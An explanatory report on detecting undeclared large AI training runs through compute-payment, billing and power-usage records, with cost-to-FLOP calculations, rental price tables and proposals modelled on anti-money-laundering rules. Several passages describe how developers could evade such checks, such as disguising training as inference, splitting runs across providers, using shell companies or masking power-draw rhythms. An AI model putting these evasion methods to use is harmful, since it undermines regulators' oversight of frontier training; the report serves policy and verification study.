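# Detecting Covert Large-Scale AI Training Through Reports of Compute Payments

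## What is compute-payment reporting, and what is it meant to detect?

Compute-payment reporting is a possible way of finding large AI training runs by tracking the payments for them. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers buy or rent. Under a reporting scheme, a bank, a chip seller or a company that rents out computing hardware would record who paid whom, how much, when and for what computing capacity. A public authority would receive the records or have the power to search them. The aim is to find developers who were required to tell a regulator about a training run but did not.

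In a hypothetical case, a young company rents 5,000 AI chips from a cloud provider for ninety days, pays in three monthly instalments, and tells no regulator that it is training a model. If the chips run day and night, the rental comes to 10.8 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), which costs $27 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. This scale is realistic and perhaps even modest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

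By the end of the ninety days, the company's bank has a record of three transfers, the provider has a record of the rental, and the machines may have left some record of their activity. It is less clear whether anyone could recognise a training run from these records.

### Compute, training and thresholds

The word "compute" can mean either the hardware that trains and runs AI models or the amount of calculation a task uses. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes the two meanings and compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. That amount is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, which corresponds to the car's speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the total. If each of the 5,000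 chips can manage at most 10^15 FLOP/s, and training keeps them at 40 per cent of that, the company's ninety days yield about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, as the same article points out. This makes training hard to detect from spending alone. A $27 million bill might come from a company training a new model or serving an old one to many people.

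A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, which the company in the example would cross. The United States also had one until President Trump revoked the executive order that contained it. Regulators like to use compute as a measure because they can find it and count it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast chips, which are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that training compute for frontier AI has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

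Payment reporting also relies on the premise that training with more compute costs more money. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) states that the compute used to train a model corresponds directly to the financial resources required. Its cost figures cover only the final large training run, excluding staff and any other computing. A developer's total payments will therefore tend to exceed the cost of that run, so a large total is a reason to ask questions but cannot be used to measure the run's compute.

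Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that the cost of AI computing made it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centres, so they rented from a compute provider. Renting involves an outside company with its own accounts. A developer that trains on chips it already owns makes no rental payment during the run.

### Understated runs and undeclared runs

Relying on developers to report themselves to a regulator can fail in two ways, and payment reports would serve a different purpose in each.

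Suppose a developer does declare a run, but reports its size as 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 6 × 10^25. The regulator would check the claim against what the developer paid for compute, much as a tax auditor checks a return against financial records. Some mismatches will be innocent, because there is no agreed rule for what to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates include only the final pre-training run (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large dataset), while the EU's law counts all the compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's costs and compute, except for work done only to reduce risks to society, and requiring itemised accounts. Rules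 like those would make it much easier to tell an understated figure from a difference in bookkeeping.

The company in the opening example has declared nothing, so the regulator has no name to look up and must search everybody's payments for a suspect. Only this kind of run is covert in the full sense, meaning that it is above a threshold and its developer has not declared it to the authority entitled to know. It is also much harder to find, because the regulator must use the payment records to form a suspicion as well as to test it.

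Writers on AI agreements draw similar but not identical distinctions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists whistleblowers and intelligence gathering under covert projects, and auditors and record-keeping under declared organisations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres, since a forbidden run can take place in a legal data centre. Shavit uses the word "covert" more broadly. His "covert adversary" is a party that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, which fits a well-known developer that owns more chips than it admits to.

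Payment reports would be close to useless if a known company rented known chips in a known data centre and told the authority it was using them for inference when it was in fact training. The run would be covert because it was undeclared, but every payment would be exactly what the authority expected to see. Detecting the run would require information about what the chips were doing.

### Payment data, billing data and usage data

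Discussions of "monitoring compute" often run together three kinds of record. They sit in different hands and answer different questions.

Payment data is the bank's record of the payer, payee, amount and date. In the example, it consists of three transfers of $9 million to a cloud provider. The transfers show that the two companies do business and on what scale, but not what the money bought. Cloud providers also sell storage, databases and ordinary web hosting, and a transfer might cover last month's use or next year's reservation.

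The provider's billing data is considerably more informative. It shows that this customer had 5,000 chips of a given model for ninety days. Egan and Heim stress that providers already charge for chips by the hour, so they can work out a customer's total FLOP without looking at any code or data. The order may also specify how the chips are networked, which Egan and Heim suggest could indicate their purpose, since training and inference tend to need different arrangements. Even so, the customer could be running a busy chatbot rather than training a model. Egan and Heim acknowledge that both activities need intensive compute, that customers' statements about their plans are hard to verify, and that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data.

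Usage data, such as power draw or activity logs, is evidence of what the chips did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes machine-learning classifiers that could distinguish training from other work, but warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, report a more encouraging result. On simulated power data, with an operator who made no attempt to evade detection, their method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs declared as inference, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The two findings are compatible because Kimpson and colleagues compared training with inference, not with work such as climate simulation. Their result is directly relevant to the uncomfortable case above, though it may not hold in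 a working data centre.

Other proposals would have the operators sort the compute by use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its workloads and shows that a large enough share of its chip-hours did not go into a large training run. A forum post, *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, suggests starting with automatic measurements that sort compute into training, inference and non-AI work.

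A compute-payment report combines the first two kinds of record. The names, amount and date are payment data, but the capacity is billing data, which a bank does not normally have. A bank and a cloud provider would therefore file quite different reports about the same $9 million. Neither report would contain usage data, so even a complete one can establish at most that a customer bought enough compute to cross a threshold. To learn whether the customer did cross it, someone has to ask, inspect or measure. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction in their policy options, listing the reporting of training compute by cloud providers and developers separately from the monitoring of workloads.

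### What the idea borrows from banking

Compute-payment reporting is modeled on the rules against money laundering, which is the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Governments cannot monitor every transaction, so they require banks to do some of the monitoring. In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act, and banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Three tools from this system can be adapted to compute payments.

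One is the identity check, usually known as know-your-customer or KYC. A bank has to establish who its customer is and who ultimately owns or controls that customer, known as the beneficial owners. FinCEN's definition, which Egan and Heim quote, covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. Egan and Heim would place a similar duty on compute providers. In the example, the check might reveal that the young company belongs to a large developer that has promised a regulator not to train anything this year. Pressure for such checks is already growing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that, under rules in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers may also need to know their customers' customers.

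Another kind of report covers every transaction above a fixed amount. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, as Egan and Heim described the rule in 2023. Banks can apply it without using any judgement, because they only have to check the amount. The existing rule concerns cash, so it would not pick up a bank transfer to a cloud provider, and a compute version would need its own threshold. If an authority required reports of every compute rental above $5 million a quarter (again an invented figure), the company's $27 million would be reported automatically, along with every legitimate rental above that amount. A widely known threshold also invites structuring, which means splitting one large transaction into pieces that each fall below it.

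A suspicious-activity report, by contrast, relies on the bank's judgement that something about a customer looks wrong. A compute provider or its bank might notice that the young company has no product, no revenue and $27 million of unclear origin. These reports can catch cases that a fixed reporting threshold misses, but only if the person reviewing the account knows what a covert training run would look like.

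Banks already file suspicious-activity reports about purchases of technology. The *FinCEN & BIS Joint Notice* of November 2023 asked financial institutions to include a special key term in reports of suspected evasion of US export controls, other than those related to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Evasion Is Target of New Tool* notes the emphasis on advanced and critical technologies and adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, uses the reports to investigate violations. This is probably the closest existing practice to compute-payment reporting. However, it is meant to detect goods going to a forbidden buyer, and a covert training run may involve a legal buyer renting compute legally.

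Authorities also combine the two kinds of report. For one operation against money laundering along the US border with Mexico, FinCEN analysed more than a million reports triggered automatically by a fixed amount and about 87,000 suspicious-activity reports, according to Mondaq's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers. Compliance with a compute-payment law could easily be just as low for its first decade if nobody enforced it.

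### Who has proposed it?

As far as the published literature shows, nobody has proposed a complete scheme devoted to compute payments. The idea has to be pieced together from related proposals, which still leave some gaps.

The closest proposal comes from Wasil and colleagues, who include "financial intelligence" among ten ways of verifying an international agreement. Governments could require financial institutions to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, monitor payments to known makers of AI chips, and compare the results with customs records. They name shell companies as the obvious way to evade these checks. The proposal is brief and concerns hardware purchases, so most of these measures would miss the company in the opening example, which bought no chips. Scher mentions rentals, but only in half a sentence, as something financial intelligence might detect when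 a state is already watching a high-risk organisation.

Egan and Heim cover the rental market thoroughly, but they rely on identity checks and billing records rather than bank transfers. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* describes proposed US rules under which cloud providers would report large training runs by foreign customers. The provider's knowledge of the run, rather than a payment, would trigger the report. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering) proposes gathering public information such as company registers, customs data, building permits and satellite images. It makes no use of confidential payment reports and calls the idea "still very raw".

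None of these authors sets a dollar threshold for reporting compute payments, a common form for banks and cloud providers, or a place to keep the records. No one has published a proposal for those parts of the scheme, and any figures given for them are worked examples.

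## How much training can be inferred from a payment?

A payment for rented chips puts a rough ceiling on the training it could have bought. The calculation takes one line:

FLOP = (payment / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Dividing the payment by the price gives the number of chip-hours the customer bought, and multiplying by 3,600 turns the hours into seconds. The peak is the maker's figure for the most operations the chip can perform in a second. Real workloads fall short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The last term, called utilisation, is the fraction of the peak that the workload achieves.

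The Nvidia H100, a widely rented chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, one chip-hour yields about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the revoked US executive order required a report, therefore needs about 70 million chip-hours, which costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Finishing in ninety days would require roughly 32,500 chips running continuously. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

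*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, gives a higher requirement of around 60,000 H100s for ninety days at 34 per cent utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. With the peak speed used above, the formula gives about 38,000. A lower assumed peak, of about 6.3 × 10^14, would account for the difference. The peak also depends on the format in which the chip handles numbers, which a bank transfer would not reveal. The figure of 9.89 × 10^14 is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some developers have already trained large language models with 8-bit numbers.

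### Which price?

If the price halves to $1, the same $140 million buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or the original run costs $70 million. The cost is also inversely proportional to utilisation. At the original price of $2, the run costs $112 million at 50 per cent utilisation and $281 million at 20 per cent. An authority can guess utilisation reasonably well, because a developer spending this much has a strong reason to keep its chips busy, but the price is much harder to guess.

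Two dollars an hour for an H100 was about right at the start of 2026. The price tracker Silicon Data, cited in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), put the price at slightly under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing capacity, reported an average of $2.73 on its own platform on 3 November. Nebius, which specialises in renting out AI chips, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found the widest range, with sellers charging from $1.49 to $12.29 for functionally the same chip. It put Google Cloud's list price at about $11.06.

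| H100 price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $140 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 (cheapest seller) | $105 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| $2.00 (worked example) | $140 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $2.73 (marketplace average, November 2026) | $192 million | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand, October 2026) | $316 million | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| $11.06 (Google Cloud list price) | $777 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |

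*All rows assume 40 per cent utilisation and the 16-bit peak.*

This spread is large enough to determine whether a customer looks suspicious. Suppose an authority sees only that the young company from the earlier example paid a cloud provider $27 million. At the cheapest price in the table, that buys 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold. At Google's list price, it buys 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. If the provider also reports that the company had 10.8 million chip-hours, the authority can estimate the compute without knowing the price. The estimate is then about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company could have crossed the threshold at any utilisation above 26 per cent. This is a strong reason to require reports to state the capacity as well as the amount paid.

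The amount of training a payment buys depends more on the seller than on the choice of chip. Nvidia's newer B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That is 2.6 times Akash's average for the H100, so a B300 has to do 2.6 times as much useful work per hour to match it on cost. This example assumes that the B300's 16-bit peak is 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then costs about $222 million on B300s at the index price and $192 million on H100s at Akash's average. At Nebius, which charges $9.50 an hour for a B300, the same run costs less on B300s ($293 million) than on H100s ($316 million).

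An authority could use a published price index, but the indices disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that, according to Ornn Data, rental prices had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 160 per cent for the H200 and 120 per cent for the B200. Silicon Data's B200 price had risen by perhaps 15 per cent by August, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Two more months of rising prices might explain some of that gap, but surely not most of it.

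Reference prices should improve now that S&P Global Energy, which publishes benchmark prices for commodities, has announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips in the United States. The assessments cover on-demand rental and interruptible rental, in which the provider can take the chips back. But a customer planning a ninety-day training run would more likely reserve chips under a contract, whose price is usually private.

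### When the ceiling is too high, and when it is too low

Even with the right price and chip, the formula gives the most computing the customer could have done, which Heim and colleagues call the customer's compute budget. This total is an upper bound on any single workload, because the customer can divide it among several training runs or use it for inference, graphics or scientific computing.

Idle time loosens the bound further. Akash notes that few customers run their chips around the clock, and that a chip used sixteen hours a day runs for 480 of the 720 hours in a month. A customer who rents on demand pays only for those 480 hours, but one who has reserved the chip pays for all 720, so the formula overstates the compute the customer used by half.

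How useful the bound is depends mostly on the customer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026). At Akash's average price for H100s, that would have paid for about fifty runs of 10^26 FLOP. A covert run costing $140 million would be 1.4 per cent of the bill, and no analyst could pick it out from the total. Payment totals therefore give almost no information about an established developer's individual runs, but they can draw attention to a newcomer, such as a company with no product or customers that spends $140 million on compute.

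The estimate can also be too low, which is the more dangerous error for an authority looking for undeclared runs. World Journal notes that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the market rate. If the contract price is $1.50 and the authority divides by $2.73, it will underestimate the compute by 45 per cent. Credits are worse, because a provider that gives a start-up free computing, or accepts shares in exchange for it, supplies chip-hours for which no payment exists.

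Prepayments distort estimates of when chips are used, as well as how much. If a company pays in December for chips that it will use from March to August, an authority that compares each quarter's payments with a quarterly threshold will see one large payment and then none, even though the chips run steadily for six months.

The formula gives an upper limit only if the authority assumes the lowest plausible price, the highest plausible utilisation and the fastest number format, and includes any credits. Using these assumptions catches more runs but also causes more false alarms. With a typical price and 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives a central estimate, and the real figure may be higher or lower.

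### What the provider's own records add

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could determine the type and size of a large workload without reading the customer's code or data. Their evidence that providers have the necessary information comes from published privacy policies and conversations with companies, including six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

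A provider can estimate the size of a workload in two ways. The "theoretical" method uses the payment formula without the price. The provider takes the chips and hours from its billing records and assumes a utilisation. The "empirical" method replaces that assumption with measurements, such as counters inside the chips, memory traffic or power draw. It is more precise, but the result is still an upper bound, because the provider cannot know that every operation contributed to the same workload. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computing, in operations per second, alongside the total. A customer who starts training a model with one provider and continues with another may stay below the threshold at each, but the rate would still be that of a very large run.

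The type of workload is harder to establish. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to have several features that a provider could observe: tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of communication among the chips, and little traffic to the outside world. Outside traffic could help distinguish training from serving a busy chatbot, because a chatbot has to exchange questions and answers with users, while a training run can go for weeks with hardly any outside contact. Providers already meter data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes charge for it. A bill might therefore contain a weak clue about whether the customer was running training or inference, though a developer could generate fake traffic.

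These records also differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake much of their identity information, but that altering the billing record of chips and hours is very difficult or impossible. Customers can disguise a workload by changing how it behaves, though this would probably slow it down. Inspecting the code and data would reveal what the workload is, but providers normally deliberately avoid doing so.

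Automatic classification looked promising in 2024. Researchers at MIT had published technical records of more than 3,000 workloads, and classifiers trained on them reached 95 per cent accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations, so the data were tidier than a commercial cloud's would be. They added that a 5 per cent error rate might be far too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, use the classifier to check the declaration, and follow up when the two do not match or the classifier's result is uncertain.

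RAND, an American research organisation, has applied game theory to the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's survey, takes two points from the analysis. The first is that the share of multiply-accumulate operations among a chip's instructions can serve as a technical signal. In these operations, which make up most AI work, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The signal should help to distinguish AI from other computing, but probably not training from inference, which uses the same operations. The second point is that identity checks depend on access to specialised measurements that reveal who the user is and what the user intends, not on a compute threshold. If that is right, a payment that converts to more than 10^26 FLOP is a poor trigger by itself, and a provider would also need grounds for looking at customers below that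 threshold.

### What researchers have shown since 2024

Little had changed by April 2026. Ansari rated billing records as usable immediately and workload classification as usable where customers cooperate. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against customers trying to evade them, and no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

Kimpson and colleagues supplied some of the missing numbers in October 2026. In the most common form of large-scale training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in the same repeated cycle, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks that rhythm as its frequency drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. They tested eight ways an operator might hide the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. In its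 strongest form, this concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, their method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

Hiding this way also made training less efficient. In small-scale experiments, the operator needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to reach the same model quality. If the penalty held at full scale, a run that would have cost $140 million would cost between $270 million and $514 million, so evading the power meter would make the payments more conspicuous. This is promising for combining power and payment evidence, but the result rests on simulated power data and small training runs, and nobody knows whether the penalty shrinks as models grow.

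*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) concerns readings from the chips themselves and distinguishes two kinds of evader. A cloud customer may disguise training as something else, but the provider takes the readings. A company that operates its own hardware could switch the readings off or falsify them, so a regulator could trust the readings only if the chips were tamper-resistant. According to the paper, methods of evasion will probably carry over fairly well between the two cases, because training needs energy in both.

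*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers numerical precision too unreliable to distinguish training from inference, though some have assumed that training needs more precise numbers. It considers it more promising to monitor a chip's memory for repeated changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), since inference doesn't change them, and estimates that a working method is less than three years away. Such a method would come much closer to direct evidence of training than a bank's or a provider's accounts.

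### A threshold in dollars or in FLOP?

A bank can apply a dollar threshold to the records it already has, but applying a FLOP threshold requires knowing what chips were used and for how many hours. A developer can also deliberately trade cost against compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives the example of training data. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, whereas data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot. If only one threshold applied, a developer could stay under a cost threshold by switching to generated data, or under a compute threshold by hiring more writers. The paper therefore recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, where exceeding either one triggers the legal requirements.

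Compute and cost can also substitute for each other when information is missing. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute produced them, but it knows what it paid. The same work can cost different amounts on different machines, but it uses the same amount of compute. In the first case, *Practical Principles* would let developers make reasonable estimates using the market value of compute, provided they document their reasoning. The developer would then be applying the payment formula itself, with the same uncertainty about prices.

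These thresholds apply to a developer's accounts for a whole project, and the paper's definition of development leaves out staff, operations and the purchase of hardware. A threshold for reporting payments would instead apply to payments as they are made, before anyone knows which project they are for, and would count them regardless of what they bought.

This breadth helps with cases of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Practical Principles* cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model partly trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys about 4 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s, which is below the EU's threshold. A developer that rented chips for both models would have payments for both on record, whatever budget it announced. If someone else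 owned the stronger model, the developer would have paid for outputs instead of chips, and a report limited to chip rental would miss the payment.

The main weakness of a dollar threshold is that no single figure suits every buyer. To catch any run of 10^26 FLOP on rented H100s, an authority would have to allow for the lowest price, $1.49 per GPU-hour, and good utilisation, say 50 per cent, which puts the threshold at about $84 million. A customer paying Google's list price, at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach that amount after only about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the target. The threshold would also go out of date quickly. On Ornn's figures for the H200, a payment that bought 100 chip-hours in January 2026 bought only 38 by October. *Practical Principles* recommends revising thresholds every three or six months.

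## Who could file the reports, and which training runs would they miss?

The young company from the earlier example rents 5,000 chips for ninety days and pays $27 million. The company, its provider, its bank and the firm that originally sold the chips could each report this to an authority, but their reports would have little in common.

| Reporter | What its report would contain | What it could not see |
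|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The customer's name and owners, 5,000 chips of a stated model, ninety days, $27 million | What the chips computed, or what else the customer rents or owns |
| Chip or server seller | An earlier sale to the provider: model, number of chips, price, delivery address | The young company, or anyone else who later rents or buys the chips |
| Bank or payment company | Three transfers of $9 million, with dates and account holders | What the money bought |
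| Developer | The model, its training compute and the dates, if the developer files at all | Very little, but it can leave things out |

### Reasons to report honestly

The compute provider has the best records of any outsider, but it would be reporting a customer worth $27 million. Some customers spend far more, such as OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A provider may also have a stake in its customer's success. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) note that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate, often through a strategic partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI. They also warn that some companies comply only with the letter of the law, partly because directors have a duty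 to maximise profits. Such a company would probably file few reports under a vague duty to report suspicious customers, but more if it had to report every rental above a fixed capacity, because an omission would be easy to prove. However, providers already investigate large customers to make sure they will pay, and Microsoft has itself called for know-your-customer rules.

A chip seller has little reason to find out where its chips go after the sale, but its reports would be hard to falsify because the buyer, the shipper and the customs office have their own records of the same goods. The reports would cover very few buyers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and the largest owners of its chips are big cloud and technology companies. An authority could therefore use the seller's reports to check how many chips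 a provider has, but not to find the young company.

A chip seller sometimes knows who is using its chips even when the user isn't its direct customer. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that an "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. When a cloud company designs its own chips, there is no chip sale to report. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, probably all or mostly for Anthropic's use.

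A bank has little stake in whether a startup's AI model succeeds, and it already employs people to file reports. But if the law punishes it only for missed reports, it has a strong incentive to report too much.

Payments can track a customer's total compute fairly well. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 from its cloud bill and from the electrical capacity it had disclosed, and the two results differed by only about 6 per cent. For the end of 2024, the estimate from the bill was about a third higher. Comparisons between customers are less reliable. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic's electrical capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain part of this difference. Epoch AI also had an advantage over a bank, because its figures already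 separated cloud computing from the companies' other spending.

A developer has all the information a regulator would want about a training run, but will not report a covert one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, EU, UK and US policy have all relied on compute figures from developers, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them. An authority still needs developers' declarations, because it cannot recognise an undeclared run without a list of the declared ones.

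### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim give most of the work to the compute provider. Their threshold, measured in FLOP, would initially be the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have crossed in 2023. The government would review it regularly with industry, and could lower it if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or raise it if defences against dangerous models improved. Without such reviews, the threshold would soon catch far more than the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calculates that a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million by the end of 2025.

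The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and the young company kept its H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the warnings would come on about day 30 and day 47, and the company would cross the threshold on day 59. If it had not passed the identity checks by then, the provider would have to cut it off.

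In practice, Egan and Heim expect the provider to know much earlier, because customers have to negotiate orders of this size in advance. They also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far more than it. But they estimate that a customer could rent two to four times as much compute in total as the training itself uses, so some customers would cross the threshold without training a model that large.

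To check a customer's identity, the provider would collect the company's incorporation papers, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would record aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would check all this against official registers at home and abroad. The customer would have to explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into any subletting. Once the rental began, the provider would watch for changes, such as a customer that had promised to serve a finished model but whose usage looked like training. It would also keep a record of every above-threshold rental that it granted or refused.

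The provider would report to the government only those customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim suggest factors such as being on a sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The young company, with no revenue and $27 million of unclear origin, would match. A well-funded subsidiary of an American technology company probably would not, even if it was training a model without telling anyone, so its file would stay with the provider. The government could close this gap by extending the profile to every above-threshold customer that has not declared a training run. This goes beyond Egan and Heim's proposal but would require few other changes to it.

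A new unit in the Department of Commerce would enforce the rules. Egan and Heim admit that it might struggle to notice when a provider neglects its checks, because the provider would know much more about the technology. They suggest serious penalties for deliberate failures, spot checks on companies, and possibly financial rewards for employees who report violations. Compliance should cost far less than in banking, because financial institutions have to check every customer, while few customers rent enough compute to train a frontier model. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022.

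### Regional totals and purchases of chips

These checks would not apply to customers below the threshold. To cover them, Heim and Egan, writing in a personal capacity, propose that the Department of Commerce collect totals from US cloud companies every six months, showing how much compute customers in each region had contracted. Cloud companies probably track these figures already, and reporting them only to the government should raise fewer antitrust concerns than sharing them among competitors.

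A sharp rise in small rentals by Chinese customers, for instance, might mean that developers were dividing large runs to avoid the threshold. Heim and Egan point out that it might also mean they were sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. In that case, the rise would be one of the few hints rental records could give of a run on chips the developer owns. However, the totals would contain no names and would be too coarse to reveal a single medium-sized customer, such as the young company, whose 5,000 H100s are about 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A ninety-day run could also begin and end between two reports.

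Neither proposal covers developers that buy their own chips. The financial-intelligence proposal from Wasil and colleagues does, by comparing banks' reports of hardware purchases with customs data. The comparison is essential because neither a large payment to a chip maker nor a shipment of servers is unusual by itself. In the customs data, Wasil and colleagues would look for a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need.

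For example, a trading company with no data centre might pay a server maker $150 million. If customs records show that the servers arrived in the company's country, the authority can visit the delivery address. If there is no record of their arrival, the servers probably went somewhere else, and the authority can ask the company where they are and the bank where the money came from.

Wasil and colleagues classify financial intelligence as a method that doesn't need the suspected country's consent, though the bank handling the payment would presumably have to be in a cooperating country. They cite a suspicious-activity report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. This is good evidence that bank reports can uncover complicated schemes, but weaker evidence that they would uncover covert training,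 because bribery is always a crime, while most buyers can purchase AI chips legally and pay openly. A buyer who wants to hide behind shell companies could also avoid customs by using locally made chips.

### Compute that leaves no payment

Reports on rentals and purchases would cover the usual ways of obtaining chips. But a purchase would be reported only once, and much frontier computing now runs on chips that the developer or its parent company already owns. Epoch AI has estimated, in H100 equivalents, how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

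| Developer | H100 equivalents (central estimate) | Source of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mainly Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX's own fleet |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so about 48 per cent of the 6.1 million total was rented and the rest came from parent companies. At the most extreme combinations of Epoch AI's ranges, the rented share could be anywhere from 30 to 64 per cent. The figures cover research, training and inference together, so the split for training alone could be different.

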